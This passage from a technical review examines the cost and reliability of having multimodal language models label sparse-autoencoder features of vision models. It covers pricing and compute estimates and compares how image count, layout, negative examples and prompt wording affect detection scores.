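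Checking the labels takes far more image tokens than generating them. Meissen and colleagues calculate a detection score, which measures how well a judge, given only the label, can predict which unseen images activate the feature. The judge sees up to 100 images that activate it and up to 100 that don't. At 64 tokens each, 200 images take 12,800 tokens per label and 1.68 billion for the dictionary, over four times the image input for labelling. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and OpenAI's count of 255 tokens per separate image, the total would be 6.7 billion.

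The judge's answers can cost more than the images. Meissen and colleagues ask the judge for a structured list with an identifier and a 0 or 1 for every image. Each entry takes roughly 15 tokens, estimated from the format, so the judge writes about 3,000 tokens per label and 393 million in all. At five times the input price, these tokens cost as much as nearly 2 billion input tokens.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists prices for Claude Opus 5.5 and the small Claude Haiku 5.5, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists prices for Gemini 4 Neon. All three companies halve their prices for batches of requests that can wait. *Google AI pricing*, on the price-comparison site LMMarketCap, lists the open 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 at $0.04 per million input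 tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens.

The totals below are in US dollars and cover the whole dictionary. They use each company's own token count, the prompt and answer lengths above, another 200 tokens for the judge's prompt, and 256-pixel test images sent separately. The Gemma row uses the patch rule's counts, but a host may count tokens differently.

| Labeller and judge | Input and output price per million tokens | Labelling | Scoring | Both, in batch |
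|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 and 50 | 5,750 | 40,100 | 22,900 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 and 20 | 2,540 | 18,500 | 10,500 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 and 15 | 1,160 | 28,000 | 14,600 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 and 0.50 | 63 | 461 | 262 |
| Gemma 3 4B, hosted | 0.04 and 0.08 | 18 | 100 | no discount listed |

These prices will quickly go out of date. OpenAI's *Flagship models* already lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 8 and 40 dollars, which would cut the cost in the top row by a fifth if the newer model counts image tokens the same way.

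Gemini 4 Neon costs less than half as much as Opus 5.5 for labelling but about 50% more for scoring, because Google sets a token allowance per image. The two grids used for labelling take 2,240 tokens, but the 200 small test images used for scoring take 56,000 even at the lowest setting, assuming each uses its full allowance. Packing the test images into nine grids at the default setting would reduce that to about 10,000. The judge would then have to identify which cells match the label, and OpenAI warns that its models struggle with precise positions, such as those of pieces on a chessboard.

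These totals exclude any reasoning a model writes before its answer. Google Cloud charges for this reasoning at the output price. If Gemini 4 Neon wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning per feature, labelling would cost about $1,970 more, and the images would no longer be the largest cost.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million features of the language model GPT-2 would cost about 1,300 dollars with Llama 3.1 or 8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly 200,000 for earlier methods. The Sonnet estimate is equivalent to 0.6 cents per feature. Labelling from two image grids costs 4.4 cents per feature with GPT-6 Astra and about 0.05 cents with Haiku 5.5, so the choice of model now affects the cost much more than the switch from text to images.

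### Computation on a team's own hardware

Teams that run open models themselves pay in computing time. Ferrando and colleagues estimate it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications, at two per parameter for every token. Finding the exemplars for a whole dictionary takes about

$$\mathrm{FLOPs}_{\mathrm{find}} \approx N \cdot T_{\mathrm{img}} \cdot 2\,(P_{\mathrm{sub}} + P_{\mathrm{SAE}})$$

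where $N$ is the number of images in the collection, $T_{\mathrm{img}}$ the number of tokens per image, and $P_{\mathrm{sub}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ the parameters of the subject model and the SAE's encoder. One pass through the collection gives the activations of every feature, so a team does this only once. Writing one label then takes about

$$\mathrm{FLOPs}_{\mathrm{label}} \approx 2P_{\mathrm{sub}}\,(T_{\mathrm{prompt}} + k\,T_{\mathrm{img}} + T_{\mathrm{answer}})$$

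with $k$ exemplars. The same $P_{\mathrm{sub}}$ appears in both formulas because the model they study also writes the labels.

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that finding the exemplars takes most of the compute when the image collection is large. How large the collection must be depends on what $P_{\mathrm{sub}}$ includes. If $P_{\mathrm{sub}}$ is the same in both formulas, the two stages take about the same compute when $N = kF$, ignoring the text tokens and the SAE. With five exemplars per feature and the 7,690 live features in their Gemma 3 dictionary, that is about 38,000 images.

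But finding exemplars requires only the vision encoder, which has about 400 million parameters, while the full Gemma 3 that writes the labels has 27 billion. Using separate parameter counts for the two stages moves the break-even point to about 2.6 million images, twice the size of ImageNet's training set. For most collections, then, writing the labels takes more compute than finding the exemplars.

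The encoder needs about $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations to process 50,000 images at 4,096 tokens each. Labelling the 7,690 features, with 200 tokens of text for each, needs about $8.6 \times 10^{18}$, over 50 times as many. The H100s that Ferrando and colleagues used could plausibly sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second each. At that rate, one GPU would find the exemplars in 7 minutes and write the labels in 6 hours, about as long as the team needed to train the SAE. Labelling a dictionary of 131,072 features would take the same GPU just over 100 hours.

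So searching a smaller collection gains little. In Ferrando and colleagues' tests, labels improved as the collection grew, with diminishing returns beyond about 15,000 images, or roughly two per feature in their dictionary. A much larger dictionary probably needs more images per feature, because it is likely to contain more features for rare things. At these rates, a team can afford to search several hundred thousand images.

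### Ways to save

Scoring accounts for at least 85% of the cost in every row of the price table, so it is the obvious place to start.

A team can estimate the average quality of its labels by scoring a random sample. Scoring a thousand features with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $306, instead of $40,100 for the whole dictionary. If the standard deviation of scores across features is 20 points, the sample's average will usually fall within 1.2 points of the dictionary's average. Sampling doesn't show which of the other 130,072 features have bad labels, so a researcher who plans to rely on a particular label should still have it scored.

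Even a full test gives only a rough score for a single label. When Meissen and colleagues repeated their scoring five times with different test images, their result had a standard deviation of 0.33 points. If this figure is for the average over all 512 features of their face dictionary, and the errors are independent, the score of a single feature has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. That is precise enough to tell a good label from a useless one, but not to rank two decent ones. Using 50 test images instead of 200 would cut the computation by about three quarters and roughly double the error.

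Using a shorter format for the judge's answer does not reduce precision. If the judge lists only the numbers of the matching images, 300 tokens should be enough, instead of the 3,000 needed for the structured list. For GPT-6 Astra, this reduces the output cost of scoring from $19,700 to about $2,000.

Caching can reduce the input cost. Providers store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less when later requests reuse it. For GPT-6 Astra, the price of the reused tokens drops from $10 to $1 per million. Features can share the same inactive images, although each needs its own exemplars. If every test begins with the same 100 photographs as its inactive half, image input for scoring costs about 45% less. The team has to check that each feature is inactive on those photographs, and a judge that always receives the inactive images first may detect this order.

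Showing the labeller fewer images saves little money. Dropping the grid of negatives takes about 2,400 dollars, or 5%, off the GPT-6 Astra total of 45,900, which might not be worth even a small loss in label quality. Using fewer exemplars makes more sense for a team that doesn't score its labels or that runs its own labeller. In Ferrando and colleagues' formula, the exemplars account for nearly all the computation per label, and going from five to three would reduce it by about 40%.

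Using a cheaper labeller saves far more. GPT-5.6 Luna follows nearly the same image rules as GPT-6 Astra, and labelling and scoring the whole dictionary with it would cost about 1,000 dollars at the prices in OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. Haiku 5.5 would cost 525 dollars. However, a cheaper model may write worse labels. When Ferrando and colleagues tested a related labelling method using Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the scores rose with model size.

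Teams could label and score everything with Haiku 5.5, then relabel the worst-scoring tenth with GPT-6 Astra for about 575 dollars. Some of that money would be wasted, because some features have no short description for a better labeller to find. The same judge should score every label, since two judges may score the same label differently. Meissen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge all their labels, including those written by Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model.

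The remaining option is to label fewer features. Skipping dead features saves little in a dictionary like Ferrando and colleagues', where 94% were alive. Labelling on demand saves much more. Their SAE allows 25 active features per image position, so a researcher studying one region of one picture may need a few dozen labels, and can reuse them later. Labelling 5,000 features, the number for which Zhang and colleagues reported results, would cost only about 220 dollars with GPT-6 Astra.

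Picking the features that fire most often to label is simple and ensures plenty of exemplars, but it leaves out features for rare things, such as an unusual lesion in a collection of tissue images. Picking features that are active on the images under study keeps these rare features in.

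## Controlled comparisons of image count, layout and prompt

Showing the labeller fewer images, or packing them all into one grid, may make its labels worse. To measure the effect of such choices, Meissen and colleagues labelled the same dictionary features many times, varying the number of images, their layout or how the images were chosen, and scored each set of labels in the same way.

The three image collections were SynthFace, which has photorealistic faces rendered from 3D models, Hancock, which has microscope images of head and neck tumours, and BigEarthNet, which has satellite pictures from ten European countries. The subject model was DINOv3, a general vision model, for faces and satellite pictures, and UNI2, a specialist model, for tissue. The dictionaries were small, with 512 features for DINOv3 and 768 for UNI2. GPT-4.1 labelled all three sets of features, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small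 open model, also labelled the face features.

### How the detection score works

For the detection score, GPT-4.1, as the judge, reads a label and gives each of up to 100 active and 100 inactive test images a 1 if the labelled concept is present and a 0 if it is not. Precision $P$ is the share of the judge's 1s that fall on active images. Recall $R$ is the share of active images that get a 1. The score combines them:

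$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A judge that flips a coin has a precision and a recall of about 0.5, so chance level is 50%.

The published figures only make sense if this calculation is done separately for active and inactive images and the results are averaged. For example, the label "Old Wooden Interior Background" has a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.55 and a score of 0.43, but the formula above can't give a score lower than both precision and recall. Averaging over the two classes would give all three numbers if the judge found the concept in 9 of 100 active images and in none of the inactive ones.

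Under the averaged version of the score, a judge that gives every image the same answer scores 33%, so a label too narrow to fit any test image does worse than random guessing. The label "Eyeglasses" scored 98%, but the correct names of 14 known face attributes averaged only 88.2%, so 100% isn't a realistic target.

From the standard deviation of 0.33 points across five repeated scorings, Meissen and colleagues also estimated how large a difference on faces has to be before it is unlikely to be chance:

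$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times \frac{0.33}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

The corresponding thresholds are 0.9 points for tissue and 0.5 for satellite pictures. Dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ assumes that each score is an average of five runs. If the scores came from single runs, the thresholds would be about 1.3, 2.0 and 1.1 points. Neither set of thresholds accounts for chance differences in which exemplars the labeller saw.

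### Most of the gain comes from the first eight images

In the comparison of image counts, the largest number was 24, which is as many as fit in one grid under GPT-4.1's token limit.

| Images and labeller | 1 exemplar | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, GPT-4.1 | 48.2% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.7% | 60.9% |
| Faces, Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.2% | 53.4% | 57.5% | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Tissue, GPT-4.1 | 64.3% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 68.1% |
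| Satellite, GPT-4.1 | 63.4% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 69.0% | 69.7% |

With one exemplar, both labellers scored slightly below chance on faces. A likely reason is that a single portrait has dozens of describable traits, and a label that combines several of them fits almost no other face.

Going from one exemplar to eight produced 79% to 95% of the total gain, depending on the row. GPT-4.1 gained 8.8 points on faces from the first three extra images and only 1.6 from the last sixteen. On tissue, the last sixteen added 0.2 points, well within the noise. Qwen3-VL-8B levelled off later, at around sixteen. The runs that showed their labellers five exemplars therefore probably lost a few points at most, although none of these three collections consists of everyday photographs.

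These results may not apply to longer lists of top-activating images, because increasing $k$ in a top-$k$ list brings in weaker images. Meissen and colleagues drew exemplars at random from a range of activations, so their additional images were about as strong as the first ones. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of adding weaker images in methods that use CLIP to match a unit's top images to a list of terms. On a convolutional network, a method that gives every image equal weight scored 14% lower with 100 images than with 30, while a method that gives stronger images more weight scored 4% lower.

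Showing the most strongly activating images does not always produce the best labels. On faces, labels mostly improved as the exemplars came from higher in the activation range. But on tissue pictures, labels scored 63.6% with the most extreme exemplars and 69.9% with images drawn from above the 40th percentile. On satellite pictures, they scored 65.0% with the most extreme exemplars and 71.2% with images drawn from above the 50th percentile.

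Meissen and colleagues also tried the filter from *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, which keeps the most similar of the top images. The filter changed the scores by half a point or less compared with taking the most extreme images.

### Four layouts, four prompts

The layout comparison covered four arrangements. "Two grids" puts exemplars in one composite picture and negatives in another. "One grid" puts exemplars in the top row and negatives in the bottom row of a single picture. "Paired" joins each exemplar side by side with a negative. "Separate" sends each image individually, alternating exemplars and negatives.

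| Images and labeller | Two grids | One grid | Paired | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 57.3% | 56.9% | 56.1% |
| Faces, Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.0% | 54.3% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Tissue, GPT-4.1 | 67.9% | 66.2% | 65.8% | 69.6% |
| Satellite, GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 69.4% | 70.4% | 71.1% |

Two grids worked best on faces with both labellers, while separate images worked best on tissue and satellite pictures. Meissen and colleagues think this is because the faces are aligned. Glasses, for example, are in the same place in every cell of a grid, which makes them easy to compare. Tissue and satellite pictures have no common arrangement, so a grid helps the labeller less.

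That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because pairing came last on tissue and second on satellite pictures, and neither collection is aligned. The number of image tokens may also matter. By OpenAI's count, a 256-pixel picture takes 255 tokens when sent separately and about 60 in a full grid, and the extra tokens could help with fine texture. One could test the alignment explanation directly by shifting and rotating the faces at random and checking whether the grids lose their advantage.

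A more serious problem is that each layout had its own prompt. With two grids, the labeller had to name the main concept and ignore small details. With separate images, it had to name "the most noticeable change between the two images", although it could receive many more than two. It also had to identify what was "present on the left and missing on the right", an instruction that seems to be left over from the paired prompt, since separate images have no left or right side.

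So the comparison can't separate the effect of layout from that of wording. The mistake most likely hurt the separate images, so their wins are more trustworthy than their losses. They won on tissue and satellite pictures despite the confusing prompt, and a corrected one might increase their lead. On faces, they lost by 3.8 points with GPT-4.1, and the prompt could account for some or all of that gap. They lost by 8.5 points with Qwen3-VL-8B, perhaps because a smaller model is worse at interpreting a confusing prompt.

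Ferrando and colleagues compared two ways of marking the active region, blacking out inactive patches and overlaying a heatmap, using the same five exemplars per feature. With Gemma 3, labels from masked images matched the location of the activation slightly better (an overlap of 0.211 against 0.198). But pictures generated from the heatmap labels activated the feature more strongly than a random photograph 79% of the time, against 72% for pictures generated from the mask labels. With InternVL3, the difference between the generated pictures almost vanished.

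### A grid of images or a list of captions

A team can also avoid large grids by having a model caption each image and a language model compare the captions. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on a related task, in which the system had to name what was more common in the first of two image sets. The team collected 187 pairs of sets, each with a known difference, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the same kind of mountain setting.

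For the grid, they tiled 20 images from each set into one picture with four rows and ten columns and showed it to GPT-4V. For the captions, the captioning model BLIP-2 wrote a short description of each image, and GPT-4 compared the two lists. In both cases, CLIP ranked the proposed differences by checking them against all the images, and GPT-4 graded the top one as wrong, partly right or right. The table gives the average grade.

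| Image pairs | Grid, GPT-4V | Captions, BLIP-2 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences mainly in style (37 pairs) | 86% | 78% |
| Easy (50 pairs) | 95% | 88% |
| Medium (50 pairs) | 75% | 75% |
| Hard (50 pairs) | 57% | 61% |

In Dunlap and colleagues' results, the grid beat captions on the two easier groups, tied on the third and lost only on the hard pairs, although they write that captions won by a large margin on every part of the test. They attribute the grid's loss to the detail that disappears when many images share one picture, which fits the resolution calculations. But the grid lost by four points on 50 pairs, or only two correct answers, so the difference could easily be chance. The two methods also used different models to process the images, so the comparison isn't purely between grids and captions.

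The choice of labeller mattered much more. Given the same kind of grid, LLaVA-1.5 scored 28% on the hard pairs, about half GPT-4V's score.

Captions also lose detail, so the caption method missed the difference between cupcakes with buttercream and cupcakes with fondant. Longer captions didn't solve this. Accuracy on the hard pairs was 61% with BLIP-2's captions, which averaged 41 characters, and 51% with LLaVA-1.5's, which averaged 391. Accuracy rose with the number of captions up to about 20 per set, then declined. GPT-4 sometimes described the captions instead of the pictures. For example, it proposed that one set had more repetition of the word "bonsai".

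Some teams still label vision units from captions alone. In one test, Chiaburu and colleagues gave the labeller captions of image patches, each with the unit's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. One unit scored 6 on "blue and white sky", 6 on a green leaf, 5 on a grassy field and 3 on a bird's feathers. If the unit responded to soft, out-of-focus surfaces, the labeller could not tell from these captions.

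### What negatives contribute

Only one of the four recent labelling prompts compared earlier included negatives. Meissen and colleagues tested whether they help, and which kind works best.

| Negatives | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL-8B | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 52.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random inactive images | 65.9% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
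| Look-alikes, by concept activations | 58.6% | 58.7% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Look-alikes, by image vector | 59.7% | 59.0% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Generated counterparts | 67.2% | 64.7% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Random negatives raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on faces by 14 points, more than going from one exemplar to 24 did. With them, the small model did slightly better than GPT-4.1. Every picture in SynthFace shows a rendered human face, so the negatives make it obvious that "human face" can't be the answer. GPT-4.1 gained only 3.9 points, perhaps because it was already better at ignoring what all the faces share. The gain on tissue was only 0.6 points, below even the lower threshold for chance. The version without negatives again needed its own prompt, so some of these differences may come from the prompt wording.

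On all three collections, GPT-4.1 did worse with look-alike negatives, such as a bird without a branch, than with no negatives. In theory, look-alikes should be more informative than random images, but Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images that differ only in the target concept are rare.

Their method of finding look-alikes may also be to blame. They take an exemplar's vector $z$ and shift it along the feature's direction $v$ until its activation $a(z)$ reaches a lower target $a^*$:

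$$z^* = z + \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,\big(a^* - a(z)\big)$$

Then they look for the real image closest to $z^*$. The target is high for an inactive image. For example, if the exemplars come from the top tenth of active images, the target is the 95th percentile of inactive ones. The search formula also doesn't require the feature to be inactive on the image it finds, so some of these "negatives" may show the concept and steer the labeller away from the right answer. In their own task, Dunlap and colleagues found that swapping roughly 30% of the images between the two sets lowered accuracy on hard pairs from 63% to 49%.

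Bouanani and colleagues used a stricter rule and got the opposite result. For each exemplar, they chose the image with the highest CLIP similarity among those on which the unit's activation was below its average. They labelled 200 features of a CLIP dictionary from everyday photographs, using open InternVL models with 8 to 38 billion parameters. Each model generated three short labels per feature, once from a three-by-three grid of exemplars alone and once with a second grid of the similar images added.

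Look-alikes increased the number of different labels from 390 to 529 out of 600. This shows variety more than accuracy, but the labels also predicted activations better. Bouanani and colleagues used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to rate how well each label fits each image, then correlated the ratings with the feature's activations. The correlation rose significantly for all but one of the labellers, by over 18% for InternVL3-38B. In one case, the exemplars were women in various settings and the look-alikes were mostly men, and the new labels correctly focused on women.

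The two results conflict less than they seem to. Qwen3-VL-8B also did about six points better with look-alikes than with none, so small open models benefited in both studies. Random negatives beat look-alikes in every column of Meissen and colleagues' table. Bouanani and colleagues didn't test random negatives, so their gain may come from having negatives at all rather than from using look-alikes. Their prompts differed in little beyond the sentences about the second grid, so wording is a less likely explanation than in the layout comparison.

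Labeller size can't explain everything, because look-alikes also helped when GPT-5.2 wrote the labels in a smaller test on 64 features for skin lesions. Across five ways of choosing the final label from a list, the correlation averaged 16.5% with only the names of diagnoses, 18.3% after adding labels written from exemplars alone, and 21.7% with labels written from both grids. Each individual figure has an uncertainty of about 2.5 points, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

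The last row of the table uses artificial negatives. Meissen and colleagues shift an exemplar's vector up and down with the same formula, and an image generator draws a picture from each version. Ideally, the two pictures show the same face with and without glasses. Artificial negatives gave GPT-4.1 its best score on faces, but only 1.3 points above random negatives, and Qwen3-VL-8B did worse with them. On tissue, they were the worst option. It's clear what a face should look like without a hat, but not what a satellite picture of open water should look like without the water. Training the generator for faces also took about three and a half days on four A100 GPUs, so random negatives are much more practical.

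Generated and random negatives worked well on partly different features. Taking the better of the two labels for each face feature raised the average score to 72.1%, from 67.2% and 65.9% for the two methods separately. Some of this gain is luck, since the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. If a single feature's score has a standard deviation of 7.5 points, as estimated earlier, picking the higher-scoring of two equally good labels would add about four points from selection alone. A fair test would choose the label using one set of images and score it on another. More than half of the 512 features scored below 75% with both labels.

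The best settings from separate comparisons may not work best together. Meissen and colleagues tested negatives with the best settings from their earlier experiments. For tissue, these were separate images, which had scored 69.6%, and exemplars from above the 40th percentile, which had scored 69.9%. If they used both together, the score with random negatives was 68.4%, lower than for either change alone. For satellite pictures, the score was likewise lower, at 69.6% compared with 71.1% and 71.2% for the separate changes.

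### The untested effect of wording

No published study appears to have changed only the wording of a labelling prompt while keeping the units, images and labeller the same. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, on a different task, in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*. They showed Gemini 1.5 Flash only the regions of each image that influenced a classifier's decision, and asked it to rate from 0 to 5 how well those regions supported the decision. They then compared its ratings with their own on 200 images.

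The correlation was 0.50 with the original prompt, 0.52 with a shorter one and 0.53 with one that asked for more detailed descriptions. Nguyen and colleagues call these differences statistically insignificant, yet conclude that prompt quality matters. The data can't support that conclusion, because with 200 images a correlation near 0.5 is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. Changing how the images were displayed had a larger effect. Replacing the mask with a heatmap reduced the correlation from 0.50 to 0.41, and adjusting how the mask faded raised it to 0.64. With GPT-4o-mini, however, the correlations for masked images and heatmaps were similar, at 0.54 and 0.53.

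Two rewordings of one prompt are too few to show that wording never matters, particularly when the instructions differ in substance. *Through the LENS* (2026) uses a prompt that opens much like Zhang and colleagues', with a "meticulous AI researcher" conducting an important investigation. But Zhang and colleagues instruct the labeller to decline when it finds no pattern, while *Through the LENS* instructs it to summarise whatever pattern it can infer, even if the examples look like noise. On a feature with no common theme, the first prompt should lead to a refusal and the second to a vague label. The two studies would then label different shares of their features even if their dictionaries were equally good.

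The number of answers requested may also matter. *ImageSet2Text* (2025), which builds on Dunlap and colleagues' method, asks a model for 15 differences at a time because the model began to propose meaningless ones when asked for 30. The paper reports this as an observation, without a score.

Researchers could easily test the prompt properly by running Meissen and colleagues' two-grid setup unchanged with several versions of the instructions, for example with and without the role, the advice to ignore small details, or permission to decline. Until someone does this, a team that copies a published prompt is relying on untested wording.

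### GPT-4.1 as judge of its own labels

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the labels in these comparisons and judged all of them. Chiaburu and colleagues also used one model, Gemma 4 12B, both to write explanations and to predict activations from them. *DECODE* (2026), a study of labels for language-model features, warns that a model may prefer its own explanations. It adds that the risk is smaller when the model classifies examples than when it gives an opinion on quality, and the detection score is a classification task.

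Meissen and colleagues' results show little sign that GPT-4.1 favours its own labels when scoring. It gave Qwen3-VL-8B's labels a higher average score than its own in nine of the eleven ways of choosing exemplars by activation. A constant preference would also cancel out in a comparison of two layouts that use the same labeller.

A weakness shared by the labeller and the judge would be harder to notice. If GPT-4.1 can't detect a fine texture, it won't name that texture when labelling, and when judging it will give a lower score to any other model that does.

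### How a wrong label can score well

Even a perfect judge wouldn't solve another problem, which Meissen and colleagues work out in an appendix. Suppose the feature really responds to branches, but the label is "bird". Let $Y$ stand for "the image shows a branch", $\hat{Y}$ for "the feature is active" and $\tilde{Y}$ for "the image shows a bird". Two numbers describe how these overlap. The first, $\varphi$, measures how closely the feature follows branches:

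$$P(Y \mid \hat{Y}) = P(\hat{Y} \mid Y) = \varphi$$

The second, $c$, measures how often birds and branches appear together:

$$P(\tilde{Y} \mid Y) = P(Y \mid \tilde{Y}) = c$$

Precision for the label "bird" is the share of active images that show a bird. If the feature's errors have nothing to do with birds, then

$$P(\tilde{Y} \mid \hat{Y}) \approx P(\tilde{Y} \mid Y)\,P(Y \mid \hat{Y}) = c\,\varphi$$

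The same reasoning gives a recall of $c\varphi$. When precision and recall are equal, $F_1$ equals both, so the score is also $c\varphi$.

If $\varphi = 0.9$ and $c = 0.8$, then of 100 images that activate the feature, 90 show a branch, and 80% of those, or 72, also show a bird. The wrong label, "bird", scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. A messier feature that does respond to birds, with $\varphi = 0.72$, gets the same score with the correct label, since $c = 1$ and $1.0 \times 0.72 = 0.72$. The score therefore can't distinguish a wrong label on a clean feature from a correct label on a messy one.

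The approximation slightly understates the problem because it leaves out birds in the 10 active images that have no branch. If half of all test images show branches, a fifth of the branchless ones will show birds, which adds two images and raises the wrong label's score to 0.74.

Comparing two labels for the same feature is safer. In this example, "branch" would score $\varphi = 0.9$ and "bird" only 0.72, so the better label gets the higher score. A higher average score for one layout or one kind of negative is therefore still reasonable evidence of better labels.

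The gap depends on the test images, however. If they almost always show birds and branches together, $c$ might be 0.98, and "bird" would score 0.88 against 0.90 for "branch". With a standard deviation of about 7.5 points for a single feature, 200 test images wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two labels reliably. Adding more images of the same kind would help only slowly, but a few dozen pictures of birds without branches, and branches without birds, could be enough.

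## Tests on units whose meaning is known

If a unit's top-activating images show birds on branches, a researcher who already knows which of the two it detects can check whether the label is right. The output neurons of a classifier have known meanings because each one stands for a named class. Researchers can also train a direction to detect a labelled attribute, or program an artificial neuron to fire on a concept they have chosen.

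### Output neurons of an image classifier

The last layer of an ImageNet classifier has one neuron for each of 1,000 classes, and training pushes each neuron to be most active on photographs of its own class. Hoang and colleagues used GPT-4V and their grid of 36 images to label the first 100 of these neurons in ResNet-50. They counted 99 of the labels as interpretable, compared with 11 for FALCON, a 2023 method by Kalibhat and colleagues that builds labels from words in web captions.

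Much of that gap comes from how often each method produces a label. FALCON labels only the neurons it rates as interpretable, and a threshold controls how many qualify. The labels it did produce were also mostly worse. It labelled the toucan neuron "parrot, yellow, head" and the scorpion neuron "swatch, carpet, iii".

"Interpretable" is a loose standard here. Hoang and colleagues describe their labels as the exact class, a broader category or a related concept. They print 16 of them, and only four name the class itself (goldfish, stingrays, scorpions and toucans). Most of the others are in this table:

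| ImageNet class | GPT-4V's label |
|---|---|
| Great white shark | sharks |
| Tiger shark | sharks |
| Hammerhead | sharks |
| Komodo dragon | reptiles |
| Red-breasted merganser (a duck) | waterfowl |
| Harvestman | spiders |
| Electric ray | spotted creatures |
| Tench | people holding fish |
| Cock | red combs on chickens |

The three shark labels are correct, but a researcher who had only the labels would think the classifier had three copies of the same neuron. The labels are probably this broad because GPT-4V was asked what a grid of hammerheads had in common, with no other sharks for comparison, and "sharks" is a correct answer to that question. Shrinking the pictures may also have hidden some detail, but a hammerhead's outline should still be recognizable at a much smaller size. Adding a second grid, of great whites, might have led GPT-4V to mention the shape of the head.

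Hoang and colleagues' own definition of the best label doesn't clearly favour "hammerhead" either, because it depends only on how reliably images with the concept outrank those without it. Suppose the hammerhead neuron ranks all 50 hammerheads in ImageNet's validation set first, then the 100 other sharks, then everything else. "Hammerhead" and "sharks" both score 1. If the neuron treats the other sharks like any other picture, "sharks" drops to

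$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5 \approx 0.67$$

A real classifier is probably closer to the first case, since sharks look alike.

Two of the odder labels may be more accurate than they seem. Anglers like to pose with a tench, so a neuron that learned the class from their photographs may well respond to the people too, and "people holding fish" could describe it better than "tench". Likewise, a red comb is a good way to tell a cock from a hen, so the "cock" neuron may respond to the comb. The class name is what the neuron was trained to detect, but the neuron may have learned something slightly different, so even here the known answer is only approximate. But "spiders" is a mistake, because harvestmen are a separate group of arachnids. FALCON did include "harvestman" among its three words for that neuron.

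The test is easy. The validation set has 50 photographs of each class, and Hoang and colleagues start from each neuron's top 50 images, so if the classifier works well, nearly every picture in the grid shows the right animal. The test uses only the first 100 ImageNet classes, which are all animals, so it doesn't cover tools, buildings or textures.

### Directions trained on labelled faces

Meissen and colleagues made their known units from SynthFace, the collection of rendered faces. The software that renders a face also records its settings, so they could extract yes-or-no answers for 14 attributes, such as whether the person has a beard. For each attribute they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes DINOv3's vector $z$ for an image and computes

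$$a(z) = \langle v, z \rangle$$

The weights $v$ define a direction, much as a decoder row does for a dictionary feature. The probe counts as active when $a(z)$ exceeds a threshold. GPT-4.1 labelled each direction from exemplars and random negatives, without being given the attribute.

Its labels had an average detection score of 85.2%, against 88.2% for the true names. The labels scored 87.5% with artificial negatives from an image generator. The true names scored below 100% partly because the probes make mistakes. Some of the recorded answers are also debatable, since the team had to decide by hand, for instance, what counts as dark hair.

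Nine of the 14 labels from random negatives mean more or less the same as the true name. Three are too narrow or add something. "Headphones" became a headset with a microphone, "mouth open" became a shouting or screaming expression, and "blonde hair" acquired "pale pigmentation". The remaining two are wrong:

- "Red lipstick" became "Dark/Black Lipstick".
- "Dark hair" became "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

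GPT-4.1 may have described the pictures correctly in both cases. The exemplars came from the top fifth of active faces, and the faces furthest along a "red lipstick" direction could be the ones with the darkest lipstick. A label based on them would then fit those extreme faces but not the typical ones.

The negatives could explain the other mistake. A person without dark hair may be blond, grey or bald, or may have their hair under a hat or scarf. If the exemplars all show plenty of hair and many of the negatives show none, visible hair separates the two grids quite well. GPT-4.1's label was a reasonable response to the instruction to name whatever is present in one group and missing from the other, but it also fits every blond person with a bare head.

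The three-point gap between the generated labels and the true names could be chance, unless the judge saw the same test images both times. If one unit's score varies by about 7.5 points from one set of test images to another, as estimated earlier, an average over 14 units varies by about 2 points, and the difference between two such averages by about 2.8. The 0.7-point gap for artificial negatives is even weaker evidence of a real difference.

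Meissen and colleagues conclude that their procedure rediscovers known concepts and that the detection score is a faithful measure of label quality. The list of labels mostly supports the first claim but supports the second less well. Two of the 14 names were wrong and three more were off, yet the average score fell by only 3 points. That is about 8 points for each of the five imperfect labels, which is roughly the noise in a single unit's score, so someone who saw only the scores might not have noticed the error on "dark hair".

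### Artificial neurons that fire on a stated concept

With trained directions, researchers still have to guess to some extent what the training produced. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) removed this guesswork by building neurons out of an object detector. They used these neurons to test MAIA, a system in which GPT-4V investigates a unit by running experiments instead of labelling it from one set of pictures.

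MAIA can request the 15 images that most activate the unit, create new ones with an image generator, or edit a picture, for example by replacing a dog with a cat. It writes a short program for each experiment, receives the activations and the highlighted regions, revises its list of hypotheses and runs another experiment. Once it decides that no more experiments are needed, it writes a description and a short label.

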